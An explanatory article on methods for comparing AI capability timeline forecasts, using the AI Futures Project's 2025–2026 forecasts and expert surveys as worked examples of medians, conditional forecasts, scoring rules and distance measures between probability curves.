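# How to compare two timeline forecasts when neither has a track record

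## What does a timeline model produce, and why can it not be scored in the usual way?

A timeline model uses assumptions and calculations to produce a probability distribution over the date of a future event, called the milestone. In artificial intelligence, the milestone is usually a level of capability, such as AI systems being able to do all the programming at a company that develops them. Different models give dates years apart for the same milestone. Past results cannot be used to judge which model deserves more trust, because the milestone happens at most once and has not happened yet.

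Two timeline models from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, are an unusually clear example of such a disagreement because the same organization published both. The first came out in April 2025 and its replacement in December 2025, and their median dates were about five years apart.

### From uncertain inputs to a spread of dates

A reader can work through the core of the April 2025 model by hand. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and time horizons were doubling every few months. The date of the milestone depends mainly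 on how many doublings separate 15 minutes from the horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, and on how long each doubling takes.

Nobody knows either quantity, so the authors gave ranges. Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years of work, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between one month and 1,200 years. Both authors put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. The other inputs include whether doublings get shorter or longer, how many months it takes to make the system cheap and fast enough (4, with a range of half a month to 30), and how far companies' internal systems are ahead of their public ones (1.2 months).

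Take the middle value of each and keep the doublings equal in length. A work year has 2,000 hours, so 10 years is 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times 15 minutes, or a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months apiece these take about 73 months. Add 4 months for cost and speed, subtract 1.2 for the internal lead, and the milestone arrives some 76 months after March 2025, in mid-2031. With a doubling time of 9 months the same sum gives 2037, and with 2.5 months it gives late 2028. (The full model also includes the help that AI gives to AI research in the meantime, which generally pulls the dates earlier.)

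Each such pass, with one random draw of every uncertain input, is called a simulation run. A computer does thousands of runs, and the resulting set of dates is the forecast. Each estimate in Lifland's May 2025 revision of the model came from 5,000 runs, and Lifland still warned against reading much into differences of a month or two.

More runs would shrink that noise but would not improve the inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". So if the forecast event happens by some date in 30% of runs, that figure expresses their belief, worked out consistently, unlike a 30% failure rate that an engineer has counted in a batch of machine parts.

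### How to read ten runs

Suppose a model produced only ten runs, with these invented results:

| Year of arrival | Runs | Share arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 10% |
| 2028 | 3 | 40% |
| 2030 | 1 | 50% |
| 2032 | 1 | 60% |
| 2035 | 1 | 70% |
| 2041 | 1 | 80% |
| 2058 | 1 | 90% |
| Never | 1 | – |

The last column gives the probability by a date, or cumulative probability, F(t), which is the total chance that the milestone arrives on or before t. For example, F(2028) is 40%. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%, here 2030. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which F reaches 10% and 90%, here 2027 and 2058. The range between them is the 80% interval that forecasters usually quote. The mode is the most likely year, here 2028.

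One of the ten runs never reaches the milestone but must still be counted, so F stops at 90% and the ten runs have no average date. The nine dated runs average 2034, but that figure applies only if the milestone arrives. If six runs had never reached the milestone, the forecast would have no median either. Published summaries may not distinguish a late arrival from no arrival. For several of the April 2025 forecasts, the upper end of the interval reads only "later than 2050", which covers both.

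The mode falls before the median here, as it tends to in real timeline forecasts, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but could come decades later. In Lifland's April 2025 runs, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named *AI 2027*, the scenario their group published alongside the model, after their most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. When the December model came out, several newspapers compared that old mode with a date from the new model. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the comparison was wrong, since part of the apparent shift was only the difference between two kinds of summary.

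The new date in those articles came instead from a single run with every input at its middle value, which need not match the median of all the runs. For the April model, such a run gives January 2027 if doubling times get shorter and September 2028 if they do not.

### The forecasts and their milestones

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Eli Lifland, a researcher there who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, built the April 2025 model with Nikola Jurkovic. Their milestone was the Superhuman Coder. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic also published a second, more elaborate model, which starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds up the gaps between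 that benchmark and real work.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier model in December, still extrapolates METR's time horizon. But the horizon now grows with "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI, scaled up for improvements in software. The model calculates how fast effective compute grows as chips, human labour and AI's contribution to research change. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, a system that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which automates all of AI research. It must also match the best human researcher's judgement about which directions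 to take, which experiments to run and what to learn from them.

In August 2026 three members of the group each published a forecast for the Automated Coder. They were Lifland, Brendan Halstead, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used an updated version of the December model and added two further ways of judging how far off the milestone is. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and the other is the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each author chose the inputs and the weights for the three methods. The results were as follows:

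| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three colleagues share one model and largely the same evidence, yet their medians span more than two years. In the group's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected even the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

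The dates in the table are adjusted, or "all-things-considered", forecasts. Each starts from a model output, which the model computes from one person's inputs, and that person then adjusts it to allow for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median that the model computed from his inputs for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead found the August model too confident and cut its 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo shifted the model's date one month earlier.

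Comparing an adjusted median with a model's output can hide a disagreement or create a false one. In April 2025, Lifland's adjusted median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030, well after the model's output. Someone who compared that 2030 with the December model's output of late 2030 would conclude that almost nothing had changed. They would also be comparing two different milestones.

### Why the usual scores do not help

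Forecasters normally earn trust by making many forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated but not very useful. Evaluators therefore also use scoring rules, which are formulas that assign a number to a stated probability given the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

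The logarithmic score is a simple proper rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry. If the forecaster believes 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61), or about −0.50. Announcing 95% to look decisive lowers the expected score to −0.64, because a dry day then scores −3.00. For a forecast of dates, the score uses the probability given to the year in which the event arrives. In the ten-run example, arrival in 2028 would score ln 0.3 = −1.20 and arrival in 2035 would score ln 0.1 = −2.30.

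A timeline model's forecast can't be checked until the arrival year is known, which may take a long time. Repeated forecasts don't build a track record in the meantime, because they can all depend on the same events. The AI Futures Project's forecasts from April and December 2025 and from April, August and November 2026 all concern the same short sequence of milestones. If AI progress is fast, every early date will look good at once, including those based on poor reasoning.

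The forecast's conditions make it even harder to score. AI Futures Project explains that the August 2026 dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed AI development, the real date could be years later, and that delay wouldn't show that any of the three forecasters was wrong.

Suppose the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028. That date lies inside the 80% intervals of all three August forecasts, as does every other date from June 2027 to April 2030. The logarithmic score would still rank the forecasters, but the ranking would be weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If one had given the year of arrival a 20% chance and another 10%, their scores would differ by ln 2, about 0.69, and someone who had trusted the two equally should then favour the first by two to one. A single toss that lands heads is equally strong evidence that a coin is two-headed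 rather than fair. Ten independent milestones with the same result would raise the odds to about a thousand to one, but a timeline model provides far fewer than ten.

Judgments about which forecast is better are even less reliable when people make them before the event. In December 2025, Lifland compared two earlier medians for the Superhuman Coder: December 2028, from the more elaborate April model, and 2030, Lifland's own adjusted forecast. Lifland wrote that 2030 "looks more right", and repeated this in August 2026. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a system that automates all of AI research, including coding, to arrive in 2027. No milestone had arrived in between, but new evidence had made the December 2028 median look better.

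Two timeline models therefore have to be compared on other grounds, and the order of the steps matters. The first step is to make sure the targets match, because the gap between two dates means little if one forecast is for the Superhuman Coder and the other is for the Automated Coder. One can then measure how far apart the two distributions are and trace the gap to particular assumptions. The next step is to test those assumptions against past data and against whatever becomes observable before the milestone. The last is to ask whether any remaining disagreement would change what anyone does.

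## Are the two forecasts about the same event?

Before measuring the gap between two dates, a reader should compare each forecast's milestone, its conditions, the statistic it reports, and the day it was made. A mismatch in any of these can put the dates years apart even if the forecasters agree completely about AI.

### The milestone

A survey of AI researchers shows how much a definition can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. One question, with 1,714 answers, was about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than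 human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. The dates for reaching 10% were much closer, 2027 and 2037.

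If one event can't happen unless another has happened, it can't be the more likely of the two by any date. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore have a median of 2047 or earlier, but the survey put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues called this surprising and could not say what caused it. One possible cause is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have been thinking of physical work or, despite the instructions, of adoption.

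The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median forecast of the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 put full automation of labor 122 years away. So if a timeline model gives 2035 for "human-level AI", its author could claim to disagree with the 2023 respondents by 12 years or by 81, depending on which survey question the model is compared with.

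Even when the definition of a milestone stays the same, the form of the question can change the forecast. Grace and colleagues randomly gave half their respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how probable the milestone was by each. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve F(t), the probability of reaching the milestone by time t, so they should agree. For high-level machine intelligence, the median was 34 years away (roughly 2057) with fixed years and 17 years away (roughly 2040) with fixed probabilities. The researchers don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Anyone comparing two forecasts based on human judgement should therefore find out which form of question each forecaster answered.

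The AI Futures Project's two coding milestones are much closer together, though the Superhuman Coder is more demanding. The project accounted for this difference in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the December model, by running that model for the older milestone, the Superhuman Coder. The medians of the April and December models, which are five years apart, are therefore both dates for the Superhuman Coder.

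A mismatch between milestones can also hide a change of mind. In August 2026, as Lifland and colleagues recalled, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. That November, Kokotajlo expected it in 2027, about a year or more earlier. A reader who compared the November forecast with Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder, which was November 2027, would miss the change.

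### The conditions

The August 2026 forecasts are conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible. That is stricter than the November condition, which rules out only a "substantial deliberate slowdown". When Lifland and colleagues adopted the August condition, they conceded that their earlier forecasts had been unclear about slowdowns. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none.

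A conditional forecast works like a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. If two forecasts both assume no slowdown and one occurs, readers can still compare them, but only as claims about what would have happened without the slowdown.

Deciding whether a particular slowdown is large enough to break the condition takes judgement. Amodei (November 2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the aim was to improve security and alignment, and no particular incident prompted the decision.

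The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic held back one training run and did not stop its research. On a strict reading, the August condition no longer holds, since a leading company chose to go slower than it could. The November condition still does, because a few days are hardly substantial compared with the 26 months between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians.

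Longer measures would matter more. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimated that the longer wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland's estimates for a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, were about two weeks and four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explained that the delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their results don't independently support Lifland's, because both used the AI Futures Project's forecasting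 model.

If a slowdown could last years, a conditional forecast has to be converted before anyone sets it beside an unconditional one. Let p be the probability that no slowdown happens. Then

F(t) = p × F_fast(t) + (1 − p) × F_slow(t),

where F_fast is the forecast without a slowdown and F_slow the forecast with one. Halstead's August forecast gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 at full speed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a slowdown has a 40% chance and would cut that figure to 30%. The unconditional probability is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%. Halstead's median would move from January 2029 to some time after January 2030 without any change of view about the technology.

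Adding an average delay to every simulation run would not replace this formula well, because slowdowns are probably more likely in the runs where AI advances fastest. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in the same post in which they moved their forecasts earlier. A slowdown would also affect forecasters unequally. If a slowdown began in January 2028, an arrival in 2027 could still have supported Kokotajlo's August median, but no result could confirm Lifland's median of January 2030.

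### The statistic

The comparison of the old mode behind *AI 2027* with a date from the new model was only one of the errors that the AI Futures Project listed in the press coverage of January 2026:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror set the old mode against a run of the new model at median inputs. The Washington Post also compared that mode with the new medians that Kokotajlo had given on social media.
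- The same four outlets presented the date shown by default on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's inputs.

The group accepted part of the blame because it had not shown its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It also changed the website to show the results of Kokotajlo's inputs first.

The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the change as "about a three-year delay". Mixing two statistics doesn't always exaggerate a change. The three-year figure matched neither the five-year gap between the old and new models' medians with Lifland's inputs nor the shift of about two and a half years in Kokotajlo's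 own median for human-level AI.

The meaning of 2027 changed before the scenario was published. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, that median had moved later, and 2027 was close only to the team's mode.

The mode and median of a single forecast can differ by more than a year. Suppose the waiting time for a milestone, counted from the start of 2026, has a lognormal distribution. Its logarithm then follows a bell curve, so the time itself can't be negative and has a long tail of late dates. If the median is 4 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.7, the 80% interval runs from 1.6 to 9.8 years. The median date is the start of 2030. The mode is the median multiplied by e^(−0.7²), which gives 2.5 years, or mid-2028. A newspaper that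 compared the mode with the median would report a delay of a year and a half, even though the forecast had not changed.

Suppose the milestone needs two things, such as enough capability and a low enough cost. Each has a waiting time like the one above, independent of the other, and the milestone arrives when both are met. A run with both inputs at their median values gives 4 years. Across all runs, each requirement is met within 4 years half the time, but both are met by then in only a quarter of runs. The median of all runs is the time by which each requirement has a 71% chance of being met, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. That time is 4 × e^(0.545 × 0.7), or 5.9 years. The run at median inputs is therefore almost two years earlier than the median of all runs, even though neither input is biased.

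The error can also go the other way. If either of two routes were enough, the event would happen within 4 years in three quarters of the runs, and the median would fall to 2.7 years. If the model only multiplied its inputs, such as the number of doublings by the length of each, there would be no error, because the median of a product of independent lognormals is the product of their medians.

Some inputs have no middle value. In the April 2025 model, doublings either get shorter or they don't, so its run at median inputs has two possible dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives December 2031 for the December model's run, so the gap between the models at median inputs is either about five years or three and a quarter. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs can also make little difference. When Lifland and colleagues extrapolated AI's skill at choosing research directions in November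 2026, they got July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on whether they allowed for that uncertainty.

### The date of the forecast

Forecasts go out of date quickly. The survey median for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive of their model's distributions. The gap between another group's August forecast and Lifland's November forecast would partly reflect the METR report, which only Lifland's group could have read before forecasting.

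The passage of time alone also changes a forecast. If the milestone has not arrived by a date s, the probability given to earlier dates has to be removed and the rest scaled up:

F(t, given no arrival by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

In the earlier ten-run example, F was 10% for 2027, 50% for 2030 and 60% for 2032. Once 2027 has ended without the milestone, the figure for 2030 drops to 40/90, or 44%, and the figure for 2032 to 50/90, or 56%. The median moves from 2030 to 2032 although nobody has revised the model. This correction accounts only for the fact that the event has not happened yet, so any other evidence requires a new forecast.

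### Restating two forecasts on the same terms

| Mismatch | How to convert | When conversion is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Different milestones | Run one model for the other's milestone. If one event requires the other, its F(t) can be no higher. | Nobody can rerun the model, and neither event requires the other. |
| Different conditions | Combine F_fast and F_slow, weighted by the chance of each case. | The forecaster left the condition unclear or gave no forecast for a slowdown. |
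| Mode against median | Read the same statistic from both full distributions. | One forecaster published only a single date. |
| Run at median inputs against median of all runs | Draw every input at random, many times, and take the median. | The model or its input ranges are not public. |
| Different forecast dates | Remove the probability of dates that have passed, or use a newer forecast by the same person. | New evidence matters, and the forecaster has published no update. |

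The five-year gap between the April and December 2025 models is measured on the same milestone and statistic, with Lifland's inputs in both. The forecasts were made eight months apart, and their conditions can't be fully matched because the group had not settled them at the time. The survey's two medians are harder to compare. Nobody knows how much of the 69-year gap comes from the definitions and how much from the way the questions were asked, so no formula can turn 2116 into a date for high-level machine intelligence.

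## What do the medians show, and what does the probability by a given date show?

In their August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder, colleagues Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the same date at the 10th percentile, but their dates differed by 14 months at the median and almost 20 years at the 90th percentile. The size of their disagreement therefore depends on the percentile. Lifland's dates were later than both of theirs at each of these percentiles.

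| Pair | Gap at the 10th percentile | Gap at the median | Gap at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Halstead | None | 14 months | 19 years 9 months |
| Halstead and Lifland | 5 months | 12 months | 20 years 9 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 5 months | 26 months | 40 years 6 months |

Some of this widening comes with any forecast of this kind. Replying to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project explained that growth in computing power and human labour slows further into the future, which spreads the uncertainty over more years. The rest comes from disagreement about how confident to be. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo made the spread of dates slightly narrower than the model's because three ways of estimating the date had given similar answers. Halstead made the spread wider than the model's.

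All three forecasts have changed since then. The November update by Lifland and colleagues implies that each now puts the probability of the Automated Coder by the end of 2027 above 50%. The August forecasts are out of date, but they make a good worked example because all three people published the same percentiles for the same milestone.

### From three dates to a whole curve

Three percentiles do not give the probability of arrival by, say, the end of 2028. To estimate it, you have to draw a curve through the three points, and the answer depends on which curve you choose.

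The method behind the figures below counts the waiting time in months from mid-August 2026, when the forecasts appeared, and takes its logarithm. It converts each probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 10% is −1.28, 50% is 0 and 90% is +1.28. It then joins the points with straight lines and converts back. This treats each half of the forecast as half of a lognormal distribution.

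Kokotajlo's forecast has a median wait of 15 months and a 90th percentile of 44. The end of 2027 corresponds to a wait of 16.5 months, which on the logarithmic scale is ln(16.5/15) / ln(44/15) = 0.089 of the way from the median to the 90th percentile. Those two points are 1.28 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, so 16.5 months is 0.089 × 1.28 = 0.11 standard deviations above the median. The curve has 55% of its area below that point, so the forecast's probability by the end of 2027 is 55%.

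Halstead's forecast provides a test of the method, because the AI Futures Project also published two other points on that curve, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A curve drawn through the three percentiles alone gives similar values, 58% and 76%. Straight lines in ordinary calendar time do much worse, giving 52% and 61%. They spread the probability evenly between 2029 and 2050, but Halstead expected most of it to fall early in that period.

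The table uses all five of Halstead's points and three each for the others.

| Probability of an Automated Coder by the end of | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 55% | 34% | 20% |
| 2028 | 78% | 49% | 37% |
| 2030 | 93% | 66% | 55% |
| 2035 | 99% | 81% | 69% |

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Those near a published percentile, such as Halstead's 49%, hardly depend on the method. Lifland's 69% lies in a four-decade gap between two published points, and if it has the same error as the three-point version of Halstead's curve, it is a few percentage points too low. Kokotajlo's 99% lies beyond the last published point, so the published percentiles establish only that it should be between 90% and 100%.

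Extrapolation can go badly wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, had given transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In a review of older forecasts, the research group Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long tail, to only the last two of these points. The curve reached 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030. Karnofsky had given no probability for either year, and Epoch AI warned that the curve would miss important parts of his beliefs.

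### Years apart or percentage points apart

A graph can show two forecasts as curves, with dates along the bottom and probability up the side. The horizontal gap between the curves is the number of years between the dates at which they reach the same probability, so the gap between the medians is the horizontal gap at 50%. The vertical gap is the difference in percentage points between their probabilities at the same date.

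The steepness of the later curve links the vertical gap between the curves (in probability) to the horizontal gap (in time). At the end of 2028, Halstead's curve stood at 49% and Lifland's at 37%, a vertical gap of 12 points. Lifland's curve reached 49% a year later, so the horizontal gap was one year. At the end of 2035 the vertical gap was again 12 points (81% against 69%), but Lifland's curve was by then so flat that it did not reach 81% until autumn 2046, a horizontal gap of nearly eleven years.

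Halstead's adjustment to the model's output had the same effect. Halstead lowered the model's 70% probability by January 2030 and its nearly 90% probability by January 2035 by about ten percentage points each. The first cut delayed the date for reaching 70% by less than two years, to late 2031. The second delayed the date for reaching 90% from about 2035 to 2050. Someone who saw only the 90th percentiles might think Halstead had rejected the model, when Halstead had only become modestly less confident in it.

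Where a curve is steep, a few months can make a large difference in probability. Kokotajlo's curve rises from 28% to 50% in the six months up to November 2027, so shifting it six months later would lower the probability for that date by 22 points. Shifting Lifland's curve by six months would change the probability for the end of 2035 by only one point.

A small difference in probability can also look like a large disagreement if the two forecasts fall on either side of 50%, because their medians can then land in different years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, disagreed with the AI Futures Project's November forecast and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Mowshowitz also wrote that, if nobody slowed down, it would be surprising not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. That implies a median in 2028,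 against 2027 for the AI Futures Project. A journalist could report that the two sides are a year apart even if their probabilities for the same date were 45% and 55%, which few people would call a dispute.

When somebody has predicted an event by a particular date, it is usually natural to compare probabilities for that date. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. A reader can see the disagreement from that figure without knowing the author's median.

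### When the curves cross

If one forecast is earlier than another at every percentile, it also gives a higher probability at every date, so it is clear who expects the milestone sooner. This was true of Halstead and Lifland. Kokotajlo's and Halstead's curves meet at January 2027, and Kokotajlo's is higher from then on. The method puts Halstead's curve up to two percentage points higher in the last months of 2026, but this difference means little because the percentiles are published only to the nearest month.

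Other pairs of forecasts do cross. In Epoch AI's review, the combined forecast of 314 users of the forecasting website Metaculus, as of October 2022, had a median of 2039. The review also included the personal forecast of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated AI timelines from the amount of computation in biological brains and evolution. Her median was 2040.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
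|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 |
| Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |

Metaculus was 14 points higher for 2030 and Cotra was 14 points higher for 2100. Somebody worried about the next few years would call the Metaculus forecast the bolder one, and somebody planning for their grandchildren would say the opposite. Both would be right, so "which forecast is shorter?" has no answer until a date is named. The medians, a year apart, give no hint of any of this. (The milestones were not identical, and Epoch AI filled in some of the values with fitted curves, so the figures show how curves can cross better than they show what the forecasters disagreed about.)

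Because the curves cross, comparing them at only one date can also mislead. Shortly after 2050 they give the same probability, so someone who checked only that date would see perfect agreement, even though the forecasts' 90th percentiles are more than a century apart.

### Three measures of the whole curve

Statisticians have several ways to sum up the difference between two distributions in one number. Three of them are useful for timelines.

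The first is the largest vertical gap between the two curves at any date, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For Kokotajlo and Halstead it is 29 percentage points, in mid-2029, when the curves are at 84% and 55%.

The second is the area between the curves, or Wasserstein distance. It is measured in years, and a vertical gap of 10 points that lasts a year adds a tenth of a year. Sorting a thousand simulation runs from each forecast by date, pairing them in order, and averaging the differences between the paired dates gives the same answer. The table stops counting at a fixed date, for reasons the next part explains.

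The third is the overlap of the densities. The density is the steepness of the curve F(t), and it shows how much probability a forecast gives to each stretch of time. The overlap is the lower of the two densities at each date, added up over all dates. It is 100% for identical forecasts and 0% for forecasts with no dates in common. In between, it measures how hard the forecasts are to tell apart. Suppose somebody picks one of the two forecasts by tossing a coin, draws a date from it and asks you which forecast it came from. With an overlap of 69%, the best strategy is right only about 65% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing.

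| Pair | Largest vertical gap | Area to the end of 2035 | Area to the end of 2050 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Halstead | 29 points (mid-2029) | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 69% |
| Halstead and Lifland | 14 points (early 2028) | 1.1 years | 2.4 years | 84% |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 41 points (about January 2029) | 3.1 years | 6.4 years | 59% |

Halstead was closer to Lifland than to Kokotajlo by all three measures. The medians show this only slightly, since Halstead's was 12 months from Lifland's and 14 months from Kokotajlo's. At the 90th percentile, Halstead was slightly closer to Kokotajlo.

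The largest vertical gap between two curves doesn't reflect how long the gap lasts, so a 29-point gap counts the same whether it lasts a month or a century. In the area between the curves, a small gap can outweigh a large one by lasting longer. Half of the four-year area between Kokotajlo's and Halstead's curves comes from after 2035, when the curves are less than 20 points apart.

Overlap doesn't measure how far apart two forecasts are. If one forecaster is certain of 2028 and another is certain of 2029, their forecasts have no overlap and the largest vertical gap is 100 points. Both numbers would be the same if the second date were 2090, but the area would grow from one year to 62. The area is therefore the most sensible of the three measures for two confident forecasters who nearly agree.

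None of these measures shows which forecast is earlier or whether the curves cross. The Metaculus and Cotra forecasts differ by 14 points in one direction and then by 14 in the other, while Halstead and Lifland differ by at most 14 points, always in the same direction. The largest gap alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a report of it should always include its date and the name of the forecaster who gave the higher probability.

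The numbers are also uncertain because the curves are. Leaving out Halstead's two extra points would raise the largest gap with Kokotajlo from 29 to 31 points and lower the overlap from 69% to 67%, so the method has little effect on these two measures, but it has a much larger effect on the area.

### Long tails and "never"

The average date is a poor summary of a forecast with a long tail. Halstead published no percentile above the 90th, so anyone who wants an average has to guess how the last tenth of the probability is spread over the years after January 2050. Reasonable guesses can give averages seven years apart. If the curve continues as it did between 80% and 90%, the average date of arrival is early 2045. If it continues at its average rate between the median and the 90th percentile, the average is late 2037. Both guesses fit everything that Halstead published.

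The full area between the curves has the same problem, because it is an average of differences between dates. For Kokotajlo and Halstead, it is nearly 17 years with the first guess and nine and a half with the second. In both cases, more than three quarters of the total comes from the last tenth of the probability, for which neither gave any details.

Stopping at a fixed date avoids this. The area to the end of 2050 treats every later arrival as arriving on the last day of 2050, and the two guesses then give nearly the same result. The reader should choose a cut-off that suits their purpose, such as the end of a law's or an investment's lifetime, and report how much probability each forecast puts after it. For a cut-off at the end of 2035, that probability is about 1% for Kokotajlo, 19% for Halstead and 31% for Lifland.

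A second remedy is to compare waiting times as ratios. Counted from August 2026, Halstead's median wait was 1.9 times Kokotajlo's (29 months against 15), and Halstead's 90th percentile was 6.4 times as far away. Halstead's waits were about 2.2 times as long when averaged on a logarithmic scale over the whole forecast, under both guesses about the tail. The drawback is that ratios depend on the starting date, because a fixed difference of a few months becomes a larger ratio as the milestone gets closer.

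Ratios, averages and the full area between the curves don't work when there is a chance that the milestone never arrives. Suppose two forecasts agree except that one gives "never" a 5% chance and the other gives it 10%. Their curves end up 5 percentage points apart and stay that way, so the area between them grows by half a year every decade, without limit. The largest vertical gap still works, and so does the overlap if "never" counts as one more possible date.

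Some people delete the runs that never reach the milestone, which changes the late percentiles most. Suppose half of the last tenth of Halstead's probability stands for "never". Deleting those runs means dividing the rest of the curve by 0.95, which moves the median only two months earlier but moves the 90th percentile from January 2050 to mid-2040. If one forecaster deletes such runs and another keeps them, their 90th percentiles could differ by almost ten years even if they hold the same view.

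It is safer to keep those runs and report any percentile the curve never reaches as "none" rather than as a distant year.

### Which statistic suits which question

| Question | Statistic to compare | August 2026 example |
|---|---|---|
| How soon do we have to be ready, if we accept a one-in-ten risk of being late? | 10th percentile | January 2027 for both Kokotajlo and Halstead |
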